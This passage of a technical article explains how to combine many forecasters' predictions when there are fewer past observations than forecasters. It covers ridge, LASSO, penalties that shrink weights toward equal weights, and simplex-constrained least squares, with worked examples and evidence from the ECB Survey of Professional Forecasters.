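# Regularised forecast combination when forecasters outnumber observations

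## Why past accuracy cannot fix the weights of many forecasters

Forecast combination merges several predictions of one quantity into a single prediction. A central bank, for example, may have sixty economists' forecasts of next year's inflation but need one number. The usual method is a weighted average, which multiplies each forecast by a number, its combining weight, and adds up the products. If each of K forecasters gets the weight 1/K, the result is the simple average. Unequal weights make sense if some forecasters deserve more trust than others, and the obvious evidence for that is their past accuracy.

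Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of combining forecasts at least to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weight-judging competition in 1906 and observed that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's real weight. According to Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, most forecasters date the theory from Reid's papers of 1968 and 1969 and from Bates and Granger (1969). Bates and Granger took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighted them according to their past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

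Learning weights from past accuracy works with two forecasters and a fairly long record of outcomes. It becomes difficult when there are many forecasters and the record is short. Let K be the number of forecasters and T the number of past periods with a known outcome. When K is close to T, the learned weights fit chance features of the record, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called estimation error. When K exceeds T, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the past outcomes exactly, and the record gives no basis for choosing among them. The choice then needs something from outside the record, such as a penalty on large weights, a constraint on their values, or a fixed rule like equal weights. Statisticians call the penalties and constraints regularisation. They agree that some such addition is necessary but not on which one to use.

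### The best weights when the errors are known

Let yₜ be the outcome in period t and fᵢₜ forecaster i's prediction of it. The combined forecast is ∑ᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ, where the wᵢ are the combining weights. Most work on combining point forecasts uses squared-error loss, under which an error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors over time, and its square root, the RMSE, is the usual accuracy measure for forecasts of a single number.

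Suppose that every forecaster is unbiased, so that the errors average out to zero in the long run, and that the weights sum to one. The error of the combination is then the same weighted average of the individual errors eᵢₜ = yₜ − fᵢₜ:

yₜ − ∑ᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ = ∑ᵢ wᵢeᵢₜ

Its variance is w′Σw. Here Σ is the K × K covariance matrix of the forecasters' errors. The diagonal of Σ holds each forecaster's own error variance, and the other entries measure how the errors of each pair move together. Minimising w′Σw subject to weights that sum to one requires Σw to be proportional to a column of ones, which gives

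w* = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

where 1 stands for a column of K ones in every place except the subscript-free exponent of Σ, and the denominator only rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The variance at these weights is 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). It cannot be larger than the variance of the best single forecaster, because giving that forecaster all the weight is one of the options. Econometricians call w* the Bates–Granger weights, although, as Wang and colleagues point out, the 1969 article dealt only with pairs and Newbold and Granger supplied the extension to more forecasters in 1974.

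If two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 4 and their errors are uncorrelated, the better one gets a weight of 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and the combination has an error variance of 0.8. The better forecaster alone has an error variance of 1, and the simple average has 1.25. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives a weight of 1.33 to the better forecaster and −0.33 to the worse one, and the error variance is, by coincidence, again 0.8. The worse forecaster's weight is negative because its error is partly an amplified copy of the better one's, so subtracting a little of it cancels some of the better one's error.

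The weights are sensitive to the correlation, though. If it is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the better forecaster's weight falls from 1.33 to 1.18, and if it is 0.9, the weight rises to 1.57. With 20 observations, or five years of quarterly data, a sample correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so someone combining the forecasts cannot rule out any of these values.

In 1984 Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed that one can get such weights without writing down Σ at all, by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise ∑ₜ(yₜ − ∑ᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ)², the sum of squared errors over the record. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, set out the three versions. Method A puts no restriction on the weights, and its solution is

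w = (F′F)⁻¹F′y

where F is the table of past forecasts, with a row for each period and a column for each forecaster, and y is the list of outcomes. Method B makes the weights sum to one and so reproduces the Bates–Granger weights. Method C adds a constant to the regression, which forces the combined errors to average zero over the record even if the individual forecasters lean to one side.

Granger and Ramanathan favoured method C, whether or not the forecasters are biased. Francis Diebold objected in 1988 that if the weights do not sum to one, the combined error contains a multiple of yₜ. Most economic series are correlated from one quarter to the next, so the combined errors will be too. Constraining the sum to one removes that term. People therefore disagreed about what to impose on the weights even with few forecasters and long records, and with many forecasters the question is unavoidable.

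### Too many forecasters for the record

The covariance matrix Σ of the forecasters' errors is unknown, but it can be estimated from past errors, prior information, or both (Clemen and Winkler, 1986). Past errors alone provide limited information. For K forecasters, Σ has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 276 for 23 forecasters and 2,016 for 63. Twenty quarters of data supply 460 individual errors for 23 forecasters and 1,260 for 63, so the larger group has fewer data points than quantities to estimate.

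When the number of forecasters, K, exceeds the number of periods, T, the solutions to methods A, B and C cannot be calculated. They all contain (F′F)⁻¹, but F′F, like a covariance matrix computed from T periods, is a K × K matrix with a rank of at most T, so it has no inverse. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, had to leave ordinary regression out of their comparison of methods for this reason.

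Regression weights become less accurate well before the number of forecasters, K, reaches the number of past observations, T. Under textbook conditions (forecasts normally distributed around zero, and independent normal noise), the expected squared error of an unrestricted regression's next forecast is 1 + K/(T − K − 1) times that of the best possible weights. With T = 20, this factor is 1.36 for 5 forecasters, 2.11 for 10, 4.75 for 15 and 19 for 18. Real forecasts do not satisfy those conditions, but the pattern matches experience. Wang and colleagues report that Chan, Stock and Watson tried a wide range of combination methods in 1999 and found very poor results from ordinary regression when the number of forecasts was very large.

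Professional forecasters read the same statistics and often use similar models, so the columns of F are nearly copies of each other and F′F is close to having no inverse even when K is small. Investors who choose portfolio weights from past returns face the same problem, with almost identical mathematics. Brodie, Daubechies and colleagues (2008) explain in *Sparse and stable Markowitz portfolios* that when the columns of returns are highly correlated, the calculation amplifies noise in some directions much more than in others, and small changes in the data produce large changes in the weights.

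An early approach, suggested by Bates and Granger, was to ignore the correlations and weight each forecaster in inverse proportion to past squared error, which requires K estimates instead of K(K + 1)/2. Newbold and Granger in 1974, and Winkler and Makridakis in 1983, found that combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to account for them. These results are slightly uncomfortable, because the correlations describe how forecasters' errors offset each other, which is a large part of what makes combining worthwhile.

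### Three forecasters and two outcomes

A small example shows how little past accuracy narrows the choice of weights. Three forecasters, A, B and C, have each predicted two past outcomes and the outcome for the next period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forecaster B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Forecaster C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Outcome | 2 | 1 | unknown |

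Each forecaster was exactly right once and missed by 1 once, so weights inversely proportional to past squared error would be equal. Any reason to treat them differently must come from how their errors relate to one another. A and B both missed in period 1, in opposite directions, while C missed in period 2.

Regression looks for weights a, b and c that reproduce both outcomes:

a + 3b + 2c = 2
a + b + 2c = 1

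Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2b = 1, so b = 0.5. This leaves a + 2c = 0.5, or a = 0.5 − 2c. There is no third equation to determine c, so the weights (0.5 − 2c, 0.5, c) fit the past perfectly for any value of c.

For the next period these weights give a combined forecast of

2(0.5 − 2c) + 2(0.5) + 3c = 2 − c

which can be any number at all. With c = 0 the forecast is 2. With c = 1 the weights are (−1.5, 0.5, 1) and the forecast is 1. With c = −8 the weights are (16.5, 0.5, −8) and the forecast is 10. All of them have a spotless record.

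The freedom arises because C's past forecasts were exactly twice A's, so adding some weight to C and taking twice as much from A leaves the combined forecasts for periods 1 and 2 unchanged. It does change the next combined forecast, because A now forecasts 2 and C forecasts 3. The doubling keeps the example simple but is not necessary. With K forecasters and T outcomes, there are always at least K − T independent ways to shift weight without changing the fit to past outcomes.

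So choosing c requires a further rule. One option is to take the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, (0.5 − 2c)² + 0.25 + c², which gives c = 0.2. Another is to take the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, |0.5 − 2c| + 0.5 + |c|. This sum equals 1 − c between c = 0 and c = 0.25, and rises as 3c after that, so it is smallest at c = 0.25, where A's weight reaches zero.

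A constraint can also fix the weights. One option is to restrict them to the unit simplex, the set of weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For two forecasters it is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle with one forecaster at each corner. In the example the weights sum to 1 − c, so this constraint requires c = 0. The simple average weights all forecasters equally, without using their record.

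| Added rule | Weights on A, B, C | Errors in periods 1 and 2 | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 0, 0.5, 0.25 | 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Unit simplex | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Simple average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, −0.33 | 2.33 |

The forecasts range from 1.75 to 2.33, and the rule accounts for all of that spread. Two of them, 1.8 and 1.75, are lower than any of the three forecasters' predictions because the weights used to produce them sum to less than one. Weights on the simplex are non-negative and sum to one, so the combined forecast always falls between the lowest and highest individual forecasts.

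Here K is only one more than T, so the simplex requirement that the weights sum to one supplied the missing third equation, and its ban on negative weights had no effect. With a fourth forecaster, one weight would again be free and the ban would start to matter. In larger problems, the ban sets most weights to exactly zero. The simple average is the only rule in the table that does not fit the past data exactly, yet it has proved hard to beat in practice.

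### Ridge and LASSO

Choosing the smallest weights among the perfect fits is the limit of something more flexible, which is to trade some fit for smaller weights. Diebold and Shin write the trade in two equivalent ways. In the penalty form, one chooses the weights that minimise

∑ₜ(yₜ − ∑ᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ)² + λ∑ᵢ|wᵢ|^q

where λ, the tuning parameter, sets the price of large weights. In the budget form, one minimises the sum of squared errors alone, subject to ∑ᵢ|wᵢ|^q ≤ s, where s is a budget that the weights may not exceed. A higher λ corresponds to a smaller s.

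With q = 2 the method is ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights. With q = 1 it is the LASSO, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996 and which penalises the sum of absolute weights (the L1 norm). Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary regression. With any positive λ, ridge has exactly one solution however large K is, and the LASSO nearly always does. It is hard to choose a good λ from a short record.

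In the three-forecaster example, the ridge and LASSO paths both have exact solutions. Ridge gives A, B and C the weights 2 + 3λ, 10 + 7λ and 4 + 6λ, each divided by λ² + 20λ + 20, so all three are positive at every λ. The LASSO gives A zero weight at every λ. As λ rises from 0 to 4, B's weight stays at 0.5 and C's falls to zero as 0.25 − λ/16. B's weight then declines as (14 − λ)/20 and reaches zero at λ = 14.

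| λ | Ridge weights | Ridge forecast | LASSO weights | LASSO forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 | 1.80 | 0, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.12, 0.41, 0.24 | 1.80 | 0, 0.50, 0.19 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.24 | 1.62 | 0, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.09, 0.22, 0.18 | 1.15 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both forecasts approach zero as λ grows, because both penalties shrink the weights toward zero. Zero is a strange forecast for a variable like GDP growth or inflation, so several econometricians shrink the weights toward other values instead.

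The exact zeros of the LASSO come from the shape of its penalty at the origin. Consider a single forecaster, scaled so that the squared forecasts sum to one, and let v be the weight that ordinary regression would give. Up to a constant the sum of squared errors is (w − v)². Ridge minimises (w − v)² + λw², with the solution w = v/(1 + λ), which is zero only if v is. The LASSO minimises (w − v)² + λ|w|, and its solution is

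w = v − λ/2 if v > λ/2
w = v + λ/2 if v < −λ/2
w = 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Moving the weight slightly away from zero improves the fit at a rate of 2|v| per unit, while the LASSO penalty grows by λ per unit. If λ is larger than 2|v|, the weight therefore stays at zero. The ridge penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is negligible for tiny weights, and ridge moves the weight off zero whenever v is nonzero. With v = 0.15 and λ = 0.4, ridge gives 0.107 and the LASSO gives 0. When there are many forecasters, the LASSO applies the same threshold to each one's contribution after allowing for all the others.

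The budget form shows the same thing geometrically. For two forecasters, the weights with |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ s fill a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one of the weights is zero. The weights with w₁² + w₂² ≤ s fill a disc. The curves of equal squared error are ellipses around the regression solution, and the constrained solution is the point where the smallest ellipse that reaches the budget set touches it. An ellipse will often touch the diamond at a corner, but it would touch the disc on an axis only by coincidence. Brodie and colleagues draw this picture for portfolios. They add that budget sets have such corners for any q up to 1, and that the minimisation is convex, and therefore tractable, for any q from 1 upward, so only the LASSO's q = 1 has both properties.

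Barring exact ties, the LASSO also keeps at most T forecasters. Suppose a solution gave non-zero weights to more than T of them. Each forecaster's record is a list of T numbers, and more than T such lists are always linearly dependent, so some shift of weight among these forecasters leaves every past combined forecast unchanged. The sum of absolute weights changes linearly along that shift until one of the weights reaches zero. If the sum rises in one direction, it falls in the other, so shifting that way lowers the penalty without worsening the fit, and the original weights were not a solution. If the sum stays constant, weight can be shifted without changing the penalty until one forecaster's weight reaches zero, and the argument can then be repeated. In the example, the shift moves two units from A for every unit added to C and lowers the penalty until A's weight reaches zero, which leaves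 two forecasters for two outcomes.

The LASSO can keep at most as many forecasters as there are observations. Given 63 forecasters and 20 quarters, it discards at least 43, even if all 63 have something to contribute. The choice of which to keep can also be arbitrary. When forecasts are highly collinear, the chosen set may change from one quarter to the next, which *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, 2012) describes as a known drawback of the LASSO.

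### The ECB survey

This literature often uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters of the European Central Bank (ECB) as its example. The ECB started the survey in the first quarter of 1999, together with the euro, and has run it every quarter since. On 30 October the ECB (2026) published the results for the fourth quarter of 2026, the 112th round by a count of quarters. Economists at banks, research institutes and other institutions in Europe forecast euro-area inflation, real GDP growth and unemployment at several horizons. For each, they give both a single number and probabilities for ranges of outcomes.

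The panel is large for a forecast survey. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, report an average of 58 respondents per round from an active panel averaging 75. Active forecasters are those who answered at least one of the previous eight rounds. The January 2026 round drew 62 responses (ECB, 2026).

A hundred-odd rounds are too short a record for weighting 60 forecasters, mainly because the panel keeps changing. No respondent has answered every round, and only 16 had answered more than 90 per cent of them by the survey's 25th anniversary. Some institutions merged, some joined forecasting networks and stopped producing independent forecasts, and a few withdrew because of their workload. Allayioti and colleagues estimate that without new recruits the number of respondents would have fallen to around 40. Even regular respondents have few rounds in common.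 About 35 panellists answered all eight rounds from the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2024, which gives K = 35 forecasters and T = 8 observations.

Economies also change, so researchers hesitate to score today's forecasters on their forecasts from twenty years ago. Conflitti and colleagues estimate the weights from a moving window of the most recent five years, or 20 quarters, as do Diebold and Shin. Diebold and Shin start scoring their methods before a full window exists, so their first estimates use five outcomes to weight 23 forecasters.

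Outcomes also arrive late. In the questionnaire, "one year ahead" is measured from the latest published figure. In the July 2026 round, that figure was GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 (ECB, 2026), so the one-year-ahead forecast was for the first quarter of 2027. That is closer to eight months away than twelve, but nobody can score the forecast until that quarter's figure comes out in spring 2027, after three more rounds.

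Researchers have to fill in the missing forecasts before they can run a regression on such data. Conflitti and colleagues used the 48 rounds from 1999 to 2010 and dropped everyone who had missed more than 25 of them, which left 63 forecasters. They replaced each missing answer with that forecaster's most recent one. Diebold and Shin kept only the 23 most frequent respondents between early 1999 and mid-2016 and filled the gaps with a statistical filter. Conflitti and colleagues compare forecasts with the first official release of each figure, whereas Diebold and Shin use the revised figures available in 2018, so error sizes from the two studies are not directly comparable.

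Filling in missing forecasts may distort the results. A forecaster who missed 25 of 48 rounds stays in the larger panel with more filled-in entries than real ones, and an old forecast carried forward looks like a bad forecast for a round in which the forecaster made none. Conflitti and colleagues tried two other ways of filling the gaps, an autoregressive model and principal components, and report that the choice did not significantly affect their results.

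## Equal weights, and penalties that shrink toward them

Weights based on forecasters' records often fail to beat the simple average, even though the simple average ignores those records. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, or the equal-weights puzzle. Diebold and Shin credit Clemen's 1989 review, and an article by Diebold in the same year, with drawing attention to it. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Stock and Watson's 2004 study of output growth in seven countries as a later example. It also cites a 2009 study by DeMiguel and co-authors, who found that portfolios with the same amount in every asset often outperform optimised ones.

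Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2010) examined the puzzle using the ECB survey in *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*. The journal version followed in 2013. Their methods included Bayesian shrinkage of the weights, and regressions that sort the forecasters into a few groups and weight only the group averages, so that only a few coefficients have to be estimated from a short record. Feng and colleagues count the study among the evidence for equal weights.

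### Why equal weights are often close to the best ones

Part of the explanation is that moderate mistakes in the weights raise the error variance only slightly. *Beating the Simple Average* (Diebold and Shin, 2017), an early version of the Diebold–Shin paper, works through the case of two unbiased forecasters with uncorrelated errors. Let φ be the standard deviation of the first forecaster's errors divided by that of the second's. The best weight on the first forecaster is 1/(1 + φ²), which is 0.64 at φ = 0.75 and 0.39 at φ = 1.25. The simple average's error variance is (1 + φ²)²/(4φ²) times the smallest possible one, a factor of 1.085 at φ = 0.75 and 1.051 at φ = 1.25. The factor grows quickly when the forecasters are very unequal, and is 1.56 for the uncorrelated pair in section 1.

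In a large panel, differences between forecasters matter even less, because most of each forecaster's error comes from events that nobody foresaw. Suppose that ten forecasters all miss the same shock, which has variance 1, and that each adds an independent error, with variance 0.5 for five of them and 1.5 for the other five. The simple average has an error variance of 1.1. If we knew these variances exactly, the best possible weights would be three times as large for the good forecasters as for the poor ones, and would reduce the error variance to 1.075, or by about 2 per cent.

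Feng and colleagues show that equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of Σ, the covariance matrix of the errors, has the same sum δ. They call this condition the Golden Criterion. It is equivalent to 1, a column of ones, being an eigenvector of Σ. The optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, and if Σ1 = δ1 then Σ⁻¹1 = (1/δ)1, so all the weights are equal.

The condition can hold even when some forecasters are more accurate than others. Each row sum is K times the covariance between one forecaster's error and the panel's average error, so the condition requires only that this covariance be the same for every forecaster. For example, three forecasters might have error variances of 1, 1 and 1.2, with a covariance of 0.7 between the first two and 0.5 between each of them and the third. Every row then sums to 2.2, because the third forecaster, though the least accurate, has smaller covariances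 with the others that offset its larger variance.

### The cost of estimating the weights

A gain of a few per cent would still be worth having, but Smith and Wallis argued in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009) that error in the estimated weights can cancel it. Under textbook assumptions, the loss from this error has an exact formula.

Assume that the forecasters' errors are jointly normal with mean zero and independent from one period to the next, and that the weights sum to one. Since the last weight is one minus all the others, the combined error is

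∑ᵢ wᵢeᵢₜ = e_Kₜ − ∑ᵢ wᵢ(e_Kₜ − eᵢₜ)

where the sum on the right runs over the first K − 1 forecasters. Choosing the weights is therefore an ordinary regression of the last forecaster's error on K − 1 differences between errors. The noise in this regression is the error of the best possible combination, with variance σ*² = 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1), and normality makes it independent of the differences.

The next combined error is this noise plus the effect of having slightly wrong weights. Let D be the table of past differences and d the list of next period's differences. The wrong weights add a variance of σ*² times the expected value of d′(D′D)⁻¹d. For normal data this expected value is (K − 1)/(T − K), a standard result on inverses of sample covariance matrices. The total is

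σ*²[1 + (K − 1)/(T − K)] = σ*²(T − 1)/(T − K)

The factor for unrestricted regression in Section 1 was slightly larger because that regression estimates one more weight. The factor does not depend on Σ, so the proportional loss is the same whether the forecasters are nearly identical or very different.

The fit to past data moves in the opposite direction. On the T periods used for estimation, the expected mean squared error is σ*²(T − K + 1)/T, which falls as forecasters join. With T = 20:

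| Forecasters (K) | Error variance on the past record, relative to the optimum | Error variance on the next forecast, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.90 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 3.80 |
| 19 | 0.10 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.05 | no finite value |

At K = 20 and K = 21 the regression still has a single solution, but the expected squared error of its next forecast is infinite. When K is 22 or more, the regression has infinitely many solutions.

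The simple average beats estimated weights if its error variance is less than (T − 1)/(T − K) times the lowest possible one. With the ten forecasters above and 20 observations, estimated weights have an expected error variance of 1.075 × 1.9 = 2.04, against 1.1 for the simple average. Limiting the increase in error variance from estimation to 10 per cent requires T = 11K − 10 observations. For 23 forecasters that is 243 quarters, or about 61 years.

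Estimated weights probably do worse on real survey data than the formula implies. One-year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so their errors are correlated over time and 20 quarters carry less information than 20 independent observations. Σ may also change over time. However, the formula applies only to weights estimated freely from the record. It doesn't favour 1/K in particular, since any weights fixed in advance avoid the estimation error. Equal weights are the natural choice for someone with no reason to favour one forecaster over another.

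The same pattern appears in real data. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, combined the top entries in the M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's daily sales. They learned weights from 21 days of outcomes and tested them on seven, measuring error as the RMSE divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's figure. Plain ridge regression, one of their benchmarks, had an error of 0.43 with 5 teams, 0.56 with 10, 0.94 with 15 and 2.31 with 20, when there were almost as many teams as training days. With 50 teams its error fell to 0.79, probably because many sets of weights then fit the training data almost perfectly and the ridge penalty favours small ones. The simple average's error stayed between 0.35 and 0.37 throughout.

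### Penalising the distance from 1/K

One compromise is to start from equal weights and use the record to move away from them. Diebold and Shin do this by changing what ridge and the LASSO penalise. Egalitarian ridge chooses the weights that minimise

∑ₜ(yₜ − ∑ᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ)² + λ∑ᵢ(wᵢ − 1/K)²

and egalitarian LASSO replaces the last term with λ∑ᵢ|wᵢ − 1/K|.

Neither needs new software. Write δᵢ = wᵢ − 1/K for forecaster i's departure from equality and f̄ₜ for the simple average in period t. The combined forecast is then f̄ₜ + ∑ᵢ δᵢfᵢₜ, and the egalitarian ridge problem becomes

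∑ₜ((yₜ − f̄ₜ) − ∑ᵢ δᵢfᵢₜ)² + λ∑ᵢ δᵢ²

Egalitarian ridge is ordinary ridge with a different outcome variable. It regresses the outcome minus the average forecast on the individual forecasts, then adds 1/K to each coefficient. The same steps with LASSO give egalitarian LASSO. In effect, the regression predicts the simple average's errors from the individual forecasts, and if the forecasts don't help predict those errors, the weights stay near 1/K.

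As λ grows, every δᵢ goes to zero and the combination approaches the simple average. Egalitarian ridge only approaches it, while egalitarian LASSO reaches it exactly once λ is at least twice the largest value of |∑ₜ fᵢₜ(yₜ − f̄ₜ)| across forecasters. As λ falls to zero, egalitarian ridge approaches the ordinary regression solution if there is only one. If many sets of weights fit perfectly, it approaches the set closest to equal weights. The argument that the LASSO keeps at most T forecasters also shows that egalitarian LASSO gives at most T forecasters a weight other than 1/K.

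In the three-forecaster example, the simple average's forecasts were 2 and 1.33 and the outcomes were 2 and 1, so the new outcome variable is 0 in period 1 and −1/3 in period 2. Under egalitarian ridge, the weights on A, B and C differ from equal weights by −(6 + λ), 10 − λ and −(12 + 2λ), each divided by 3(λ² + 20λ + 20).

| λ | Egalitarian ridge weights | Forecast | Egalitarian LASSO weights | Forecast |
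|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.23, 0.50, 0.13 | 1.87 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.08 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.41, 0.22 | 2.02 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.31 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.28 | 2.14 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 14 | 0.32, 0.33, 0.31 | 2.22 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.33 |

The forecast now moves toward the simple average of 2.33 instead of toward 0. Egalitarian LASSO leaves A at exactly one third for every λ, just as the plain LASSO left it at zero. Neither penalty makes the weights sum to one, and at the smallest λ the ridge weights sum to 0.87.

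### Equal weights as a prior belief

The ridge penalty can be interpreted as a Bayesian prior. Suppose that, before seeing the data, someone believes that each weight is normally distributed around 1/K with variance τ², and that outcomes differ from the right combination of forecasts by normal noise with variance σ². The most probable weights given the data are then the egalitarian ridge weights with λ = σ²/τ². A stronger belief in equal weights means a smaller τ² and so a larger λ. Egalitarian LASSO corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at 1/K.

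Diebold and Pauly had already shrunk combining weights in this way in 1990, using a prior from Zellner that produces a simple formula:

w = w₀ + [g/(1 + g)](ŵ − w₀)

Here w₀ is the prior mean, such as equal weights, ŵ is the ordinary regression solution, and g sets how loose the prior is. The resulting weights lie on a straight line between w₀ and ŵ. Their approach was empirical Bayes, which also uses the data to help set the prior's strength. Because the formula needs ŵ, in this form it fails when K exceeds T, whereas egalitarian ridge still works.

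The two methods also shrink differently. Zellner's prior shrinks every departure from equal weights by the same proportion, while ridge shrinks most the departures that have little effect on the past combined forecasts. Professional forecasts resemble each other, so moving weight from one forecaster to another changes the combination only slightly, whereas raising all the weights together changes it a lot. A moderate λ therefore keeps the weights nearly equal, while past data still determine their sum. Capistrán and Timmermann got a similar effect directly in 2009 by regressing the outcome on a constant and the simple average, which corrects only the average's level and scale.

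### Evidence from 2026

Feng and colleagues tested a blend similar to Diebold and Pauly's. They forecast the return on US stocks over Treasury bills from 13 predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio and inflation, with a separate regression for each. They combined the 13 forecasts using weights λ/K + (1 − λ)ŵᵢ, where λ = 1 gives equal weights and λ = 0 gives the estimated optimum. They estimated ŵ on the first part of a 132-month record, chose λ on the rest, and tested on January 2007 to August 2019. The table shows each method's percentage reduction in mean squared error relative to forecasting the historical mean return. The ranges for the blend cover five ways of splitting the record.

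| Horizon | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.3 | −19.8 | 0.8 to 5.4 |
| 3 months | 3.0 | −25.9 | 2.9 to 3.8 |
| 6 months | 7.7 | 1.7 | −9.7 to 6.2 |
| 12 months | 16.8 | 42.3 | 14.5 to 32.4 |
| 24 months | 35.5 | 65.9 | 29.1 to 37.6 |

At the one-month horizon the blend beat the historical mean, although both of its components did worse than the mean. The p-values for the blend's gain range from 0.06 to 0.25. At six months it did worse than equal weights in every split. In one configuration, the chosen λ was above 0.9 in 66 per cent of months at the one-month horizon and 85 per cent at three months, so the blend was usually close to the simple average.

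Estimated weights did far better at 12 and 24 months. Feng and colleagues attribute this to error covariances that persist at long horizons and lie further from the Golden Criterion. They may be right, but 152 test months contain only about six separate 24-month periods. At one month, the estimated weights had a mean squared error about 20 per cent above that of equal weights, although with K = 13 and T = 132 the (T − 1)/(T − K) factor is only 1.10. Estimation error under a constant Σ does not explain all of that gap, and changes in Σ probably account for some of the rest.

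The target does not have to be 1/K. Su and colleagues shrink toward a set of reference weights s that depends on past accuracy. Their weights are non-negative, sum to one, and minimise

f(∑ᵢ wᵢ²(μᵢ − μ̄)²) + λ∑ᵢ(wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where μᵢ is forecaster i's current forecast, μ̄ is the average of the current forecasts, and f is either the identity or a logarithm. They also try an entropy penalty in place of the squared distance. The first term takes weight away from forecasters who are far from the consensus today, and the second returns some of it to those with good records. No regression of outcomes on forecasts is involved.

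Su and colleagues averaged six versions of the method and compared the result with the simple average. On the M5 data the error was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent lower, depending on the number of teams. On the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, with a 16-quarter record, it was 4.1 per cent lower for GDP growth (p = 0.08), 5.7 per cent for the change in unemployment and 2.5 per cent for inflation. Three methods that weighted forecasters only by their past performance did worse than the simple average in eight of nine comparisons on the US survey, where forecasters come and go, although most of them did better than it in the larger M5 pools. They also tried Diebold and Pauly's shrinkage, but left it out of their tables because it did worse than one of those three methods. The gains therefore seem to depend on the current forecasts at least as much as on the choice of target.

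Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, applied the egalitarian penalties to forecast reconciliation. Separate forecasts of a total and its parts rarely add up, and reconciliation adjusts them until they do. They proved that the standard linear method amounts to combining several candidate forecasts of each bottom-level series. One candidate is the series' own forecast, and others come from subtraction, such as the forecast of the total minus the forecasts of all the other parts. This result allowed them to shrink the candidates' weights toward equality.

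Their larger test used 63 monthly series on Australian unemployment, with 16 candidates for each of the 48 bottom-level series. When they estimated the error covariances directly from the sample, adding a penalty cut the RMSE by 2 to 6 per cent, from 24.14 to between 22.62 and 23.75. When they first stabilised the covariance matrix by shrinking it toward a one-factor model, the RMSE was 22.60 without a penalty and 22.34 with the best one. On a smaller set of electricity series, the penalty gained less than 1 per cent with either covariance estimate. Shrinking the weights and shrinking the covariance matrix seem to be largely substitutes, so the penalty helps most when the covariance estimate is poor.

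### Whether every forecaster belongs in the pool

Diebold and Shin also state the main objection to their own egalitarian penalties, which is that using them assumes every forecaster "belongs" in the combination. Even a forecaster with nothing to contribute is pulled toward a weight of 1/K. The LASSO version selects forecasters to receive a weight of exactly 1/K, but has no tendency to drop any. This can be a strange assumption in the reconciliation problem, where a forecast made by subtracting 47 other forecasts from a total carries the errors of all 48, yet the penalty pulls its weight toward the same value as the direct forecast's.

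A poor forecaster does little damage to the simple average of a large panel. Suppose that n forecasters share a common error and that each also has an independent error with variance v. Adding a forecaster who shares the common error and has an independent error with variance u improves the average if u is less than (2 + 1/n)v. The new forecaster's independent error can therefore have twice the variance of the others' and still improve the average. If there are 22 forecasters, with v = 1 and a common error variance of 1, adding one with u = 10 raises the average's error variance by only 1.4 per cent.

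Equal weights do less well when many of the forecasters are poor. With no common error, five forecasters with variance 1 and fifteen with variance 10, averaging all twenty gives an error variance of 0.39, while averaging only the five good ones gives 0.20. A penalty centred on 1/20 allows the second result only if the track record outweighs the penalty and is good enough to identify the five. On the ECB survey, the values of λ that were best in hindsight reduced both egalitarian methods to the simple average, and Diebold and Shin then turned to dropping forecasters before averaging.

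## Non-negative weights that sum to one

Dropping forecasters does not have to be a separate step, because least squares on the unit simplex already gives most of a large panel a weight of zero. Conflitti and colleagues argue that the simplex constraint is all the regularisation that such a panel needs. They choose the weights that minimise

∑ₜ(yₜ − ∑ᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ)² subject to ∑ᵢ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0

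There is no λ in this problem, so nobody has to choose one from a short record.

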